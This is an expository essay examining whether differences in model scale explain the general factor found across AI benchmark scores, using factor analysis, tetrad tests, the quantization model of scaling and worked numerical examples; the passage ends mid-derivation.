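# Model scale as a common cause of the general factor in AI benchmark scores

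## The general factor across models and the question it raises

Large language models are neural networks, trained on huge amounts of text, that answer questions, write programs and do other language tasks. Developers and outside evaluators compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark tests school arithmetic, another European history, and another the repair of faulty software. Although these subjects have little in common, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Researchers summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical variable that they compute from the correlations between tests across many models.

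The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed one underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a cause inside people or only a summary of the differences between them, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The same disagreement arises for AI models, but researchers can partly measure one obvious possible cause, the large differences in the resources that models receive.

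### From scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. The correlation between two columns measures how closely the two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the rank order of the models, which makes it more reliable when many scores are close to the maximum. Tests form a positive manifold when every pair of them correlates positively across the models.

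*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the correlations among twelve tests for 591 models. Three of the tests are GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, and a set of reading questions on European history.

| | Arithmetic | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
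| Mathematics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |

Factor analysis checks whether a few unobserved variables could reproduce such a table. With a single factor *F*, a model's standardised score on test *i* is λᵢ*F* plus a remainder specific to that test. λᵢ is the test's loading, its correlation with the factor. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. The table above therefore gives three equations: the loadings of arithmetic and mathematics multiply to 0.80, those of arithmetic and history to 0.68, and those of mathematics and history to 0.80. The solution is a loading of about 0.82 for arithmetic, 0.97 for mathematics and 0.82 for history.

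Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the squares are 0.68, 0.94 and 0.68, and their average, 77%, is the first factor's share of total variance. Some analysts instead report the share of common variance, which counts only the variance that all the extracted factors together account for. The example has only one factor, so its share of common variance is 100% by construction, even though 23% of the total variance lies outside it. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of tests with the largest variance and does not separate out the variance unique to each test. For the same three tests, the first component accounts for 84% of total variance. A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures was used.

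Three tests are too few for a meaningful check of the one-factor model, because the model has three loadings to fit only three correlations. With twelve tests, it has to fit 66 correlations with twelve loadings, so it can fail.

### The first large study

Ilić, an independent researcher, and Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, downloaded data on 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and their scores. Many of the models were slight variants of one another, which can inflate the correlations, so the researchers thinned the sample in several ways. The strictest method left the 591 models. Less strict methods left samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which gave very similar results.

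All 66 correlations between the twelve tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The model that fit them had a general factor on which all twelve tests loaded, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and a few extra links between closely similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the total variance. A single factor did not fit well, and neither did the four-part structure that the two researchers had borrowed from theories of human ability.

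Human figures are lower. Ilić and Gignac cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests, and general factors that account for 40 to 50% of the variance. Part of the gap probably comes from measurement. Benchmarks can run to thousands of questions and models do not tire, so the scores contain less of the random error that lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human range. The choice of tests matters too. Nine of the twelve came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and three of those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. None of the twelve tested spatial ability, which broad human batteries include. A fairer comparison might be with the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, where the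 average correlation is 0.55 to 0.60. That is still below the models' figure, but the gap is smaller.

Ilić and Gignac also compared factor scores with parameter count. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and models in use at the time had from a few hundred million to more than a hundred billion of them. Across 577 models, the general factor had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with parameter count and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. The Spearman correlation is higher partly because the relationship is curved, with factor scores rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

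### Newer models and other tests

The models in that sample are now old, and most were small, but the pattern also appears in newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so models that rank high in one subject tend to rank high in others. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. Almost any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so, as Epoch AI warns, benchmarks with results spread over many years will show inflated agreement.

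Three analyses from 2026 extracted a first factor or component from recent data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores for 156 models from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. All ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used the same firm's July 2026 leaderboard, which included four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Krakauer used a much smaller data set from published reports.

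| Study | Models | Tests | First-factor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance; first principal component 79.4% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component 90% of total variance |

(Zhu's 96 are configurations with scores on all twelve tests, and one model can appear at several effort settings.)

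The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which tests and models are included. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports a share of only about half. Its set of benchmarks was more varied, and it had to estimate many missing scores. The direction of the correlations varies less. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 131 of those benchmarks correlate positively with the models' scores on the first component.

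Researchers agree much less about the factors beyond the first. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them as well as on the data. One strict rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than those a same-sized table of random numbers would produce. Applied to Zhu's data, it keeps one factor.

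Several factors and a general factor can also coexist. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, and all three rise with model size. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models. The structure that treated benchmarks as unrelated reproduced the correlations worst. A structure with a general factor and a separate specific factor for each benchmark was best or tied for best at predicting held-out answers. So the dispute is mostly about how much detail to add beneath the general factor.

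Such regularity has practical uses. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the equation

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_b the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues say plainly that one number cannot capture a model's abilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. It predicts most scores well anyway. C_m is a position on a scale, though, and the equation would work equally well whatever produced that position.

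### Scale

Scale, meaning the resources that go into a model, is the first explanation to consider for why one model is stronger than another across benchmarks. It includes the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Scaling laws are empirical patterns in how performance improves as these quantities grow. They usually describe a model's error in predicting text, which falls along a smooth curve, with smaller gains from each further doubling of resources.

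Parameter count is only a proxy for scale, because two models of the same size can differ many times over in how much text they were trained on. Ilić and Gignac could not include training-data size because they found figures for too few of their models. Parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it accounts for about 29% of the variance in that factor. The rest could reflect data, compute, training methods or something else. Later work on this gap includes *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which reports a reanalysis with the effect of a fitted scaling law removed from the scores.

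### Differences between models and the workings of one model

A general factor is a between-model finding about differences across a population of models. It cannot be computed from one model, because a single model has only one score per test, which leaves nothing to correlate. A within-model claim is about how a single model is organised, for instance whether the same internal process handles both arithmetic and history. Discussions of a model's "general ability" can easily confuse the two. Krakauer distinguishes them with two terms from the debate over human intelligence, using psychometric *g* for the statistical regularity and psychological *g* for a single capacity that causes it.

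A general factor can appear across models without a general-purpose process inside each one, and vice versa. Across towns, for example, the number of bakeries correlates with the number of dentists because both grow with population. A factor analysis of towns would therefore yield a strong general factor for amenities, even though bakeries and dentists do unrelated work. Conversely, if every model contained the same all-purpose process and it worked equally well in all of them, it would add nothing to the differences between models and so would not contribute to the factor.

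Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and tune their models against well-known benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. Any of this could produce or strengthen correlations between tests, in which case we could learn little from those correlations about how a model works internally.

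Several explanations could account for the general factor:

- Scale is a common cause, something that influences many variables and so makes them correlate without their influencing one another. More parameters, data and compute strengthen many separate circuits at once, a circuit being a set of components inside a model that together carry out a particular computation.
- Each model contains a unified mechanism, one process that does substantive work on all the tasks and whose quality sets performance on them. Ilić and Gignac lean tentatively towards something of this kind.
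- Each test draws on many small components, and different tests correlate because their sets of components overlap.
- Skills support each other during training, so that progress in one speeds up progress in the rest.

Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. It concludes that benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

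Some of these explanations can also be true together. Scale might affect test scores by improving a unified mechanism, which would make the mechanism a mediator, a variable through which a cause works. One could expect a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor in that case, and equally if scale strengthened a thousand circuits that never interact.

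## The argument that scale alone can produce the general factor

The simplest explanation of the general factor requires no theory of what happens inside a language model. It runs as follows:

1. The models in a typical sample differ in scale by orders of magnitude, that is, by repeated factors of ten.
2. Greater scale raises scores on nearly every task.
3. Scores on different tasks therefore rise and fall together from model to model, and factor analysis summarises this shared movement as a general factor.
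4. Neither premise mentions a component that several tasks share, so a general factor can appear across models that contain no such component.

The two premises and some algebra establish only that scale alone could produce the general factor. Some researchers make the stronger claim that scale does produce most of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, for instance, treats the dominant factor as a proxy for model size. This stronger claim also needs evidence that other differences between models contribute little.

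### Evidence for the premises

The evidence supports the first premise, that models differ widely in scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that the 29 models Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, so the largest was about 1,300 times the size of the smallest. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a month later, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost 90 times as many. Samples that cover several years vary even more, because the compute used to train language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017.

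The second premise needs more care because large and small models often differ in much besides scale. Comparisons are cleaner within a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the total variance.

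They estimated each model's training compute as six times its parameter count times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Then they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute, one family at a time. In all twelve families that they show, a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variance (R² above 0.9). Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount to the component.

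This is an early result from models that are now old, and most families supplied only a few points, which a straight line can fit easily. But agreement across twelve families is harder to attribute to chance. The slopes ranged from 0.13 per tenfold increase for Meta's OPT models to 0.58 for CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on program code. The benchmarks also contributed unequally to the component, a weighted sum in which arithmetic had a weight of 0.55 and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a weight of 0.08.

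Newer support comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted their capability scale without any information about compute, so their method does not force capability to rise with compute. Within three families of Llama models, with four models in each, they expected and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

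For single benchmarks, Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. This slope applies only above 10²⁴ operations, because most models trained with less compute do little better than guessing. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Both slopes come from models of different ages, and newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, so better training methods probably account for part of the apparent effect of compute.

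Developers have also varied size deliberately. Ilić and Gignac cite Google's tests of its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not linearly on every test.

The argument holds even if scale improves some tasks more than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's factual knowledge from its linguistic competence. The logarithm of model size accounted for 81% of the variance in factual knowledge and about 50% in linguistic competence, and the slope for knowledge was twice as steep. As long as both slopes are positive, the two abilities will tend to rise together. A task on which larger models did worse would correlate negatively with the rest, so the word "nearly" in the second premise allows for occasional exceptions to the positive manifold.

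### A linear model of the common cause

A short equation makes the argument exact. For any one language model, let *s* be the base-10 logarithm of its scale, so that adding 1 to *s* means multiplying the resources by ten. The score on test *j* is then

score_j = a_j + b_j*s* + e_j.

Here a_j is a constant, b_j is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in scale, and e_j is everything else that affects the score. Across the sampled models, *s* has standard deviation σ and e_j has standard deviation τ_j. The crucial assumption is that the remainders e_j are independent of scale and of one another. Once a model's scale is known, an unexpectedly good history score therefore does not help predict its arithmetic score.

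Two tests then have only *s* in common, so their covariance is b_i b_j σ². The variance of one test is b_j²σ² + τ_j², the part due to scale plus the part due to everything else. The correlation between test *j* and scale is therefore

ρ_j = b_jσ / √(b_j²σ² + τ_j²),

and dividing the covariance of two tests by their standard deviations gives

r_ij = ρ_i ρ_j.

The correlation between two tests is the product of their separate correlations with scale. A one-factor model requires this same pattern, with *s* as the factor and ρ_j as the loading of test *j*. For example, the R² values for knowledge and linguistic competence correspond to correlations with size of 0.90 and 0.71. If size were all the two abilities had in common, they would correlate at about 0.64.

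In this equation, holding *s* fixed removes every correlation between tests. Philosophers and statisticians say that a common cause "screens off" its effects from one another. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) explains that the latent variable in a factor model has the same formal property, which encourages people to read it as a cause. Here the cause would be training resources, and factor analysis would produce the same loadings without any data on those resources.

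Holding the other test scores fixed cannot replace measuring scale in a check for screening off. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) points out that two tests of one factor never become independent given the other tests, unless one of those tests measures the factor perfectly. For example, if twelve tests all correlate at 0.59, any two of them still correlate at about 0.09 after adjustment for the other ten.

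### Vanishing tetrads

The product rule has a consequence that researchers can check from scores alone. Take any four tests, split them into two pairs, and multiply the correlations of the two pairs. There are three ways to make the split, and under a single common cause all three give the same answer:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

Each product contains ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ and ρ₄ exactly once, so the products are equal. If the four tests correlate with scale at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the products are 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which all come to 0.302. Statisticians call the differences between such products tetrads, and say that tetrads vanish when they equal zero. Spearman introduced this condition as a test of his theory of intelligence.

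Passing the test would not identify the cause. The equations hold whether the cause is compute, a mechanism inside each model, or any other single variable that affects all the tests linearly. They can also hold without a single cause. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three products are equal when one hidden variable drives three of the tests and a second drives the fourth. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) recounts that Spearman and others took vanishing tetrads as sufficient proof of one factor until Heywood showed in 1931 that, in general, the correlations must meet a further condition.

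Failing the test is more informative, and real benchmark scores do fail it. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In the data of Ilić and Gignac, it correlates at 0.58 with arithmetic, 0.61 with mathematics and 0.79 with European history. Combining these figures with the correlations among the other three tests gives the following products:

| Pairs | Product of correlations |
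|---|---|
| HellaSwag–arithmetic and mathematics–history | 0.58 × 0.80 = 0.46 |
| HellaSwag–mathematics and arithmetic–history | 0.61 × 0.68 = 0.41 |
| HellaSwag–history and arithmetic–mathematics | 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.63 |

The first two products are close, but the third is much larger. This is roughly what one would expect if the two mathematical tests had something in common besides scale, and the two language tests did too. Scale with independent remainders is therefore too simple to explain these scores, which fits Ilić and Gignac's finding that a single factor did not describe them well.

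The extra links need not reflect separate abilities. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) notes that the classical test assumes linear relationships. But benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as scale increases, flat while a test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum. The models in this sample averaged 72% on HellaSwag and 61% on history, against 43% on mathematics and 18% on arithmetic. Scores on easy tests rise at smaller scales than scores on hard tests, so curvature alone could make the two easier tests resemble each other more than they resemble the harder ones.

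If the expected score on each test rises with scale and the remainders are independent, every pair of tests must correlate positively, whatever the shapes of the curves. Scale can therefore explain this positive manifold even where curvature prevents an exact one-factor pattern.

### A worked example and the effect of a narrow range

The size of the correlations depends on how widely the sampled models differ in scale. Suppose scores on each of twelve tasks rise 12 points per tenfold increase in scale, the slope Denain found on GPQA Diamond. Suppose also that everything else adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 8 points, a figure chosen for illustration.

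With σ = 0.8, differences in scale produce a standard deviation of 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 points on every test. That is a variance of about 92, and the remainder has a variance of 64, so any two tests correlate at 92 / (92 + 64) = 0.59. When twelve tests all correlate at *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 11*r*) / 12 of their total variance, which is 62% here.

| σ | Ratio of scale across the middle two-thirds of models | Correlation between any two tests | First component's share of total variance |
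|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.59 | 62% |
| 1.2 | 250 | 0.76 | 78% |

(The second column assumes that *s* follows a bell curve. Twelve uncorrelated tests would give a first-component share of 8%.)

The tasks, the slopes and the amount of unrelated variation are the same in every row. Only the choice of models changes, and this turns a dominant general factor into a barely detectable one. If scale is the main common cause, the factor should shrink when researchers restrict the sample to models of similar scale.

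A weak factor could be undetectable in a small sample. With σ = 0.2 and 20 models, sampling error would make roughly a third of the 66 correlations negative. It would also inflate the first component's share of the variance, since twelve columns of random numbers for 20 models typically give a first component with about a quarter of the variance. A study of similar models therefore needs a large sample, or at least a comparison with random data, to interpret its first-factor share.

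Besides warning about results spread over many years, Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might rank some models differently when the results cover only a short period. One of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, has results only for models released since December 2024. Epoch AI did not measure how much the correlations fall when scale is held constant.

Models trained with equal compute can still differ in capability, which complicates the prediction. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, although estimates from their three model families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. Their central estimate is that capability rises by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, so two years of better methods would add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute. Ruan and colleagues similarly treat model families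 as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A sample of models with equal compute but different release dates could therefore still show a strong general factor, because training methods would act as a second common cause.

Scale does not seem to fully explain the general factor. In the worked example with σ = 0.8, a model's average score on the twelve tests would correlate with scale at 0.97. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count correlated with the general factor at only 0.54. The models in that sample also varied less in size than the extremes suggest, with a median of 7.24 billion parameters and a mean of 14.19 billion. If the logarithm of parameter count followed a bell curve, its standard deviation would be between 0.4 and 0.5. With that spread, the example gives a correlation between tests of around 0.3, but the observed average was 0.73.

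Steeper slopes or differences in training data could close part of that gap, but parameter count alone is unlikely to have produced a factor that strong. Anyone defending the stronger claim has to rely on data and compute as well as parameter count, and has to show that training methods add little to the effect of scale.

### In what sense scale is external

One objection to calling scale an outside cause is that parameters are part of the model. Ilić and Gignac compare parameter count with the density and connectivity of neurons, which some studies link to cognitive ability in people and other animals. If denser brain tissue made people better at every mental test, psychologists would probably say they had found a biological basis for *g*. By the same reasoning, one could say that the effect of parameter count is itself an internal general ability.

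The objection has less force for data and compute, the other two ingredients of scale, because they are inputs to training and afterwards affect answers only through the resulting parameter values. Developers settle model size, data and compute before anyone tests the finished model. In this sense, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls model size an "exogenous upstream cause" of capabilities, though it cautions that its statistical analysis does not support causal inference. However, scale is unlikely to be independent of the quality of the training method, because developers often try out methods on small models and use the most compute on those that work best.

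The dispute about a unified mechanism in language models is over whether one process carries the effect of scale to all the tasks. Such a process would make the general factor mechanistic, in Krakauer's terms, and not merely statistical. Scale could be a property of the model without there being such a process, just as population is a property of a town whose bakers and dentists do separate work.

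A small change to the linear model shows why benchmark scores have trouble settling this. Let *m* be the quality of a unified mechanism, which depends on scale and on other influences *u*:

*m* = c*s* + *u*

score_j = a_j + d_j*m* + e_j

Substituting the first line into the second gives a score of a_j + d_jc*s* + d_j*u* + e_j. If *u* is the same for every model, this is the original equation with b_j = d_jc and a different constant. The correlations and loadings are then identical, and so is the shrinkage in a narrow range of scale. A factor that disappears among models of equal scale would therefore be compatible with a unified mechanism whose quality depends entirely on scale.

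If *u* varies between models, it affects every score through the term d_j*u*, so some correlation remains among models of equal scale. This correlation would appear if some developers had built a better general-purpose process than others, but it would also appear if better training data had strengthened many separate circuits.

Two circuits are separate, for this argument, if improving or damaging one would leave the other's performance largely unchanged. Circuits can be separate in this sense even in a dense neural network, where all the parameters take part in computing every output and no task has parameters entirely to itself.

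## Models in which scale strengthens many separate circuits

The linear model assumes that scale raises scores on every test, but does not explain how extra parameters and data could improve many unrelated circuits. Theories of scaling laws can supply an explanation, because they describe what a larger network learns that a smaller one does not. The theory closest to the argument is the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to explain why error falls so smoothly as networks grow.

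### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of skills and facts, such as continuing a numbered sequence or supplying "time" after "Once upon a". They call each item a quantum, meaning an indivisible module inside the network that retrieves a fact, runs an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. Each quantum is, in effect, one small circuit. The model makes four assumptions:

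1. Skills are discrete. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which skills it has.
2. Some skills are useful more often than others. A well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so a single number *n* describes how far down the list it has got.
3. The frequencies of use follow a power law. The skill at rank *k* helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability p_k, which is proportional to k^(−(α+1)) for some positive α.
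4. Every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A network with *N* parameters therefore has room for about *n* = *N*/*C* skills.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and that the loss on it is *b* if the network lacks the skill and *a* if the network has it. After *n* skills, the average loss is

L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α).

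All the loss above the floor *a* comes from skills the network has not yet learned, and their combined frequency shrinks as n^(−α). Substituting *N*/*C* for *n* gives the scaling law for parameters:

L(N) − a ∝ N^(−α).

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D*p_k examples of the skill at rank *k*, so the last skill the network learns is the one for which *D*p_n = τ. This gives

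n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and L(D) − a ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, ten times the parameters bring ten times as many skills and cut the loss above the floor to 40% of its previous value. Ten times the data bring only about five times as many skills and cut that loss to 52%, because each further skill is rarer than the last. The loss has the same scaling exponent for training steps as for data if the time a network takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up.

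Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label identifying the subtask. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits, chosen at random for that subtask, contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the researchers widened the network from 10 to 500 neurons, or enlarged the training set, it solved more subtasks, roughly starting with the most frequent. Average loss fell smoothly even though loss on each subtask dropped suddenly. So at least in a toy setting, scale can improve hundreds of unrelated abilities without any general ability underlying them.

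The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. Loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, rather than the theoretical 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at several sizes. Across the six smallest, loss fell as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh did not fit the trend. To look for individual skills, they grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's successful predictions by the similarity of their gradients, which indicate how training would adjust each parameter to improve a given prediction. Predictions that rely on the same module should have similar gradients.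 Many of the clusters made sense, including one of numbered sequences.

If the theory is right, the sizes of these clusters should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The measured slope is therefore compatible with the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

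### Two tasks with no skill in common

The following example is an inference from the model of Michaud and colleagues, who did not discuss correlations between benchmarks. Suppose an arithmetic test draws on the skills at ranks 2, 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, and a history test on those at ranks 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000. Each skill is worth 20 points.

| Skills learned (*n*) | Arithmetic score | History score |
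|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 80 |

The two scores correlate at exactly 1 across these four models, although the tests have no skill in common. Deleting the skill at rank 20 from the largest model would lower its arithmetic score by 20 points and leave its history score unchanged, so the circuits are separate in the sense defined earlier.

The correlation is perfect only because of the convenient ranks, but it would be positive for any ranks. Of any two models, the one with more skills scores at least as high on both tests, so the product of their differences in arithmetic and history scores is never negative. The covariance of the two scores is half the average of this product over all pairs of models. The covariance, and therefore the correlation, is positive as long as the model with the most skills scores higher on each test than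 the model with the fewest.

In this picture, the general factor would be an estimate of *n*, a count that does no work on any question.

As it stands, the model predicts too much agreement. If every network learned the same skills in the same order, all tests would rank the networks identically, apart from ties, but the mean rank correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. The order of learning must therefore differ between networks. Training text plausibly affects this order, since adding program code makes coding skills more frequent, so the network learns them earlier. Michaud and colleagues also suspect that a network's random starting values influence which skills it learns.

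### Parameters, data and training time

Parameters and data are separate limits in the 2023 model, and whichever is tighter determines *n*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a later version, due to Michaud, in which both limits always matter:

n = 1 / (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α))).

Here *U* is the number of different tokens in the training text, and *A* and *B* are constants to be fitted. If the two terms in the denominator are equal, doubling the parameters increases *n* by only a third.

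Xu and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using repeated passes over 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They compared this formula with the widely used Chinchilla law, which adds one loss term for parameters and another for data. They also tested their own variant, SoftQ, which has an extra constant that controls how abruptly one limit gives way to the other.

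| Law | Typical error, all 20 models | Typical error, predicting the 400-million-token models from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Michaud's formula | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 |

(Errors are root-mean-square differences between predicted and actual loss.)

These results support the idea that parameters and data affect loss through one joint quantity, but they do not show that this quantity is a count of skills. They also come from small models trained on unusually little text.

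*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revises the account of training time. The researchers trained a small network on two unrelated odd-or-even tasks, one of them ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, because the network made rapid progress on it once it had learned the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect and trace it to training methods that rescale each update, which lets a frequent skill dominate the updates until the network has learned it.

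In the extreme case where every skill takes the same time to learn, the exponent for training steps rises from α/(α+1) to α. In experiments on the 500-subtask problem, the exponents for the best-performing settings tended to fall between these values. The difference matters little for the general factor, because longer training increases *n* in both cases.

### Aggregation over many circuits

Scale might affect any one circuit only slightly, since chance and the choice of training text matter too. Scores on two tasks can still correlate strongly if each task depends on many circuits.

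Suppose each task score is the sum of *m* circuits, no circuit serves both tasks, and any two circuits correlate at r₀ because scale affects both. If every circuit has variance 1, the variance of one task score is *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)r₀. The covariance between the two scores is *m*²r₀, since there are *m*² ways to pair a circuit from one task with a circuit from the other. Dividing gives the correlation between the tasks:

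r = m r₀ / (1 + (m − 1)r₀).

| Circuits per task (*m*) | Correlation between tasks when r₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

With r₀ = 0.05, scale accounts for only 5% of the variance in each circuit. But scale affects every circuit in the same direction, so its effects add up in the sum, while the other influences largely cancel out. The equation is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be.

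There is some evidence that real tasks depend on many skills. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. The loss dropped at one size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. If the quantization model is right, predicting even a single token usually requires several skills, and a benchmark with thousands of questions must require far more.

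The formula is sensitive to the assumption that circuits within a task have nothing in common besides scale. History circuits probably do, because a developer who adds more history books to the training data improves many of them together. If circuits within a task correlate at r_w and circuits in different tasks at r₀, the correlation between tasks becomes *m*r₀ / (1 + (*m* − 1)r_w). For r₀ = 0.05, r_w = 0.10 and *m* = 100, it is 0.46 instead of 0.84. With these values of r₀ and r_w, adding more circuits can't raise it above 0.5, because aggregation averages out variation specific to single circuits but not variation shared across a subject.

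Like the linear model, the formula works for any common influence, including a unified mechanism that slightly improved every circuit.

### Competition for a limited budget

The discussion so far has assumed that skills for one task do not impair performance on the other. In a network of fixed size, though, parameters that store historical facts may not be available for arithmetic. This competition could make history and arithmetic scores correlate negatively.

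Let *n* now be a model's total budget of circuits. One task gets a share *q* of it and the other gets 1 − *q*, so their scores are *qn* and (1 − *q*)*n*. Suppose that *q* averages one half across models, has variance *v* and is independent of *n*. Let μ be the mean of *n*, and let *c* be its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The average of *n*² is then μ²(1 + c²), the average of *q*(1 − *q*) is 1/4 − *v*, and the average of *q*² is 1/4 + *v*. It follows that

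covariance = μ²[c²/4 − v(1 + c²)]

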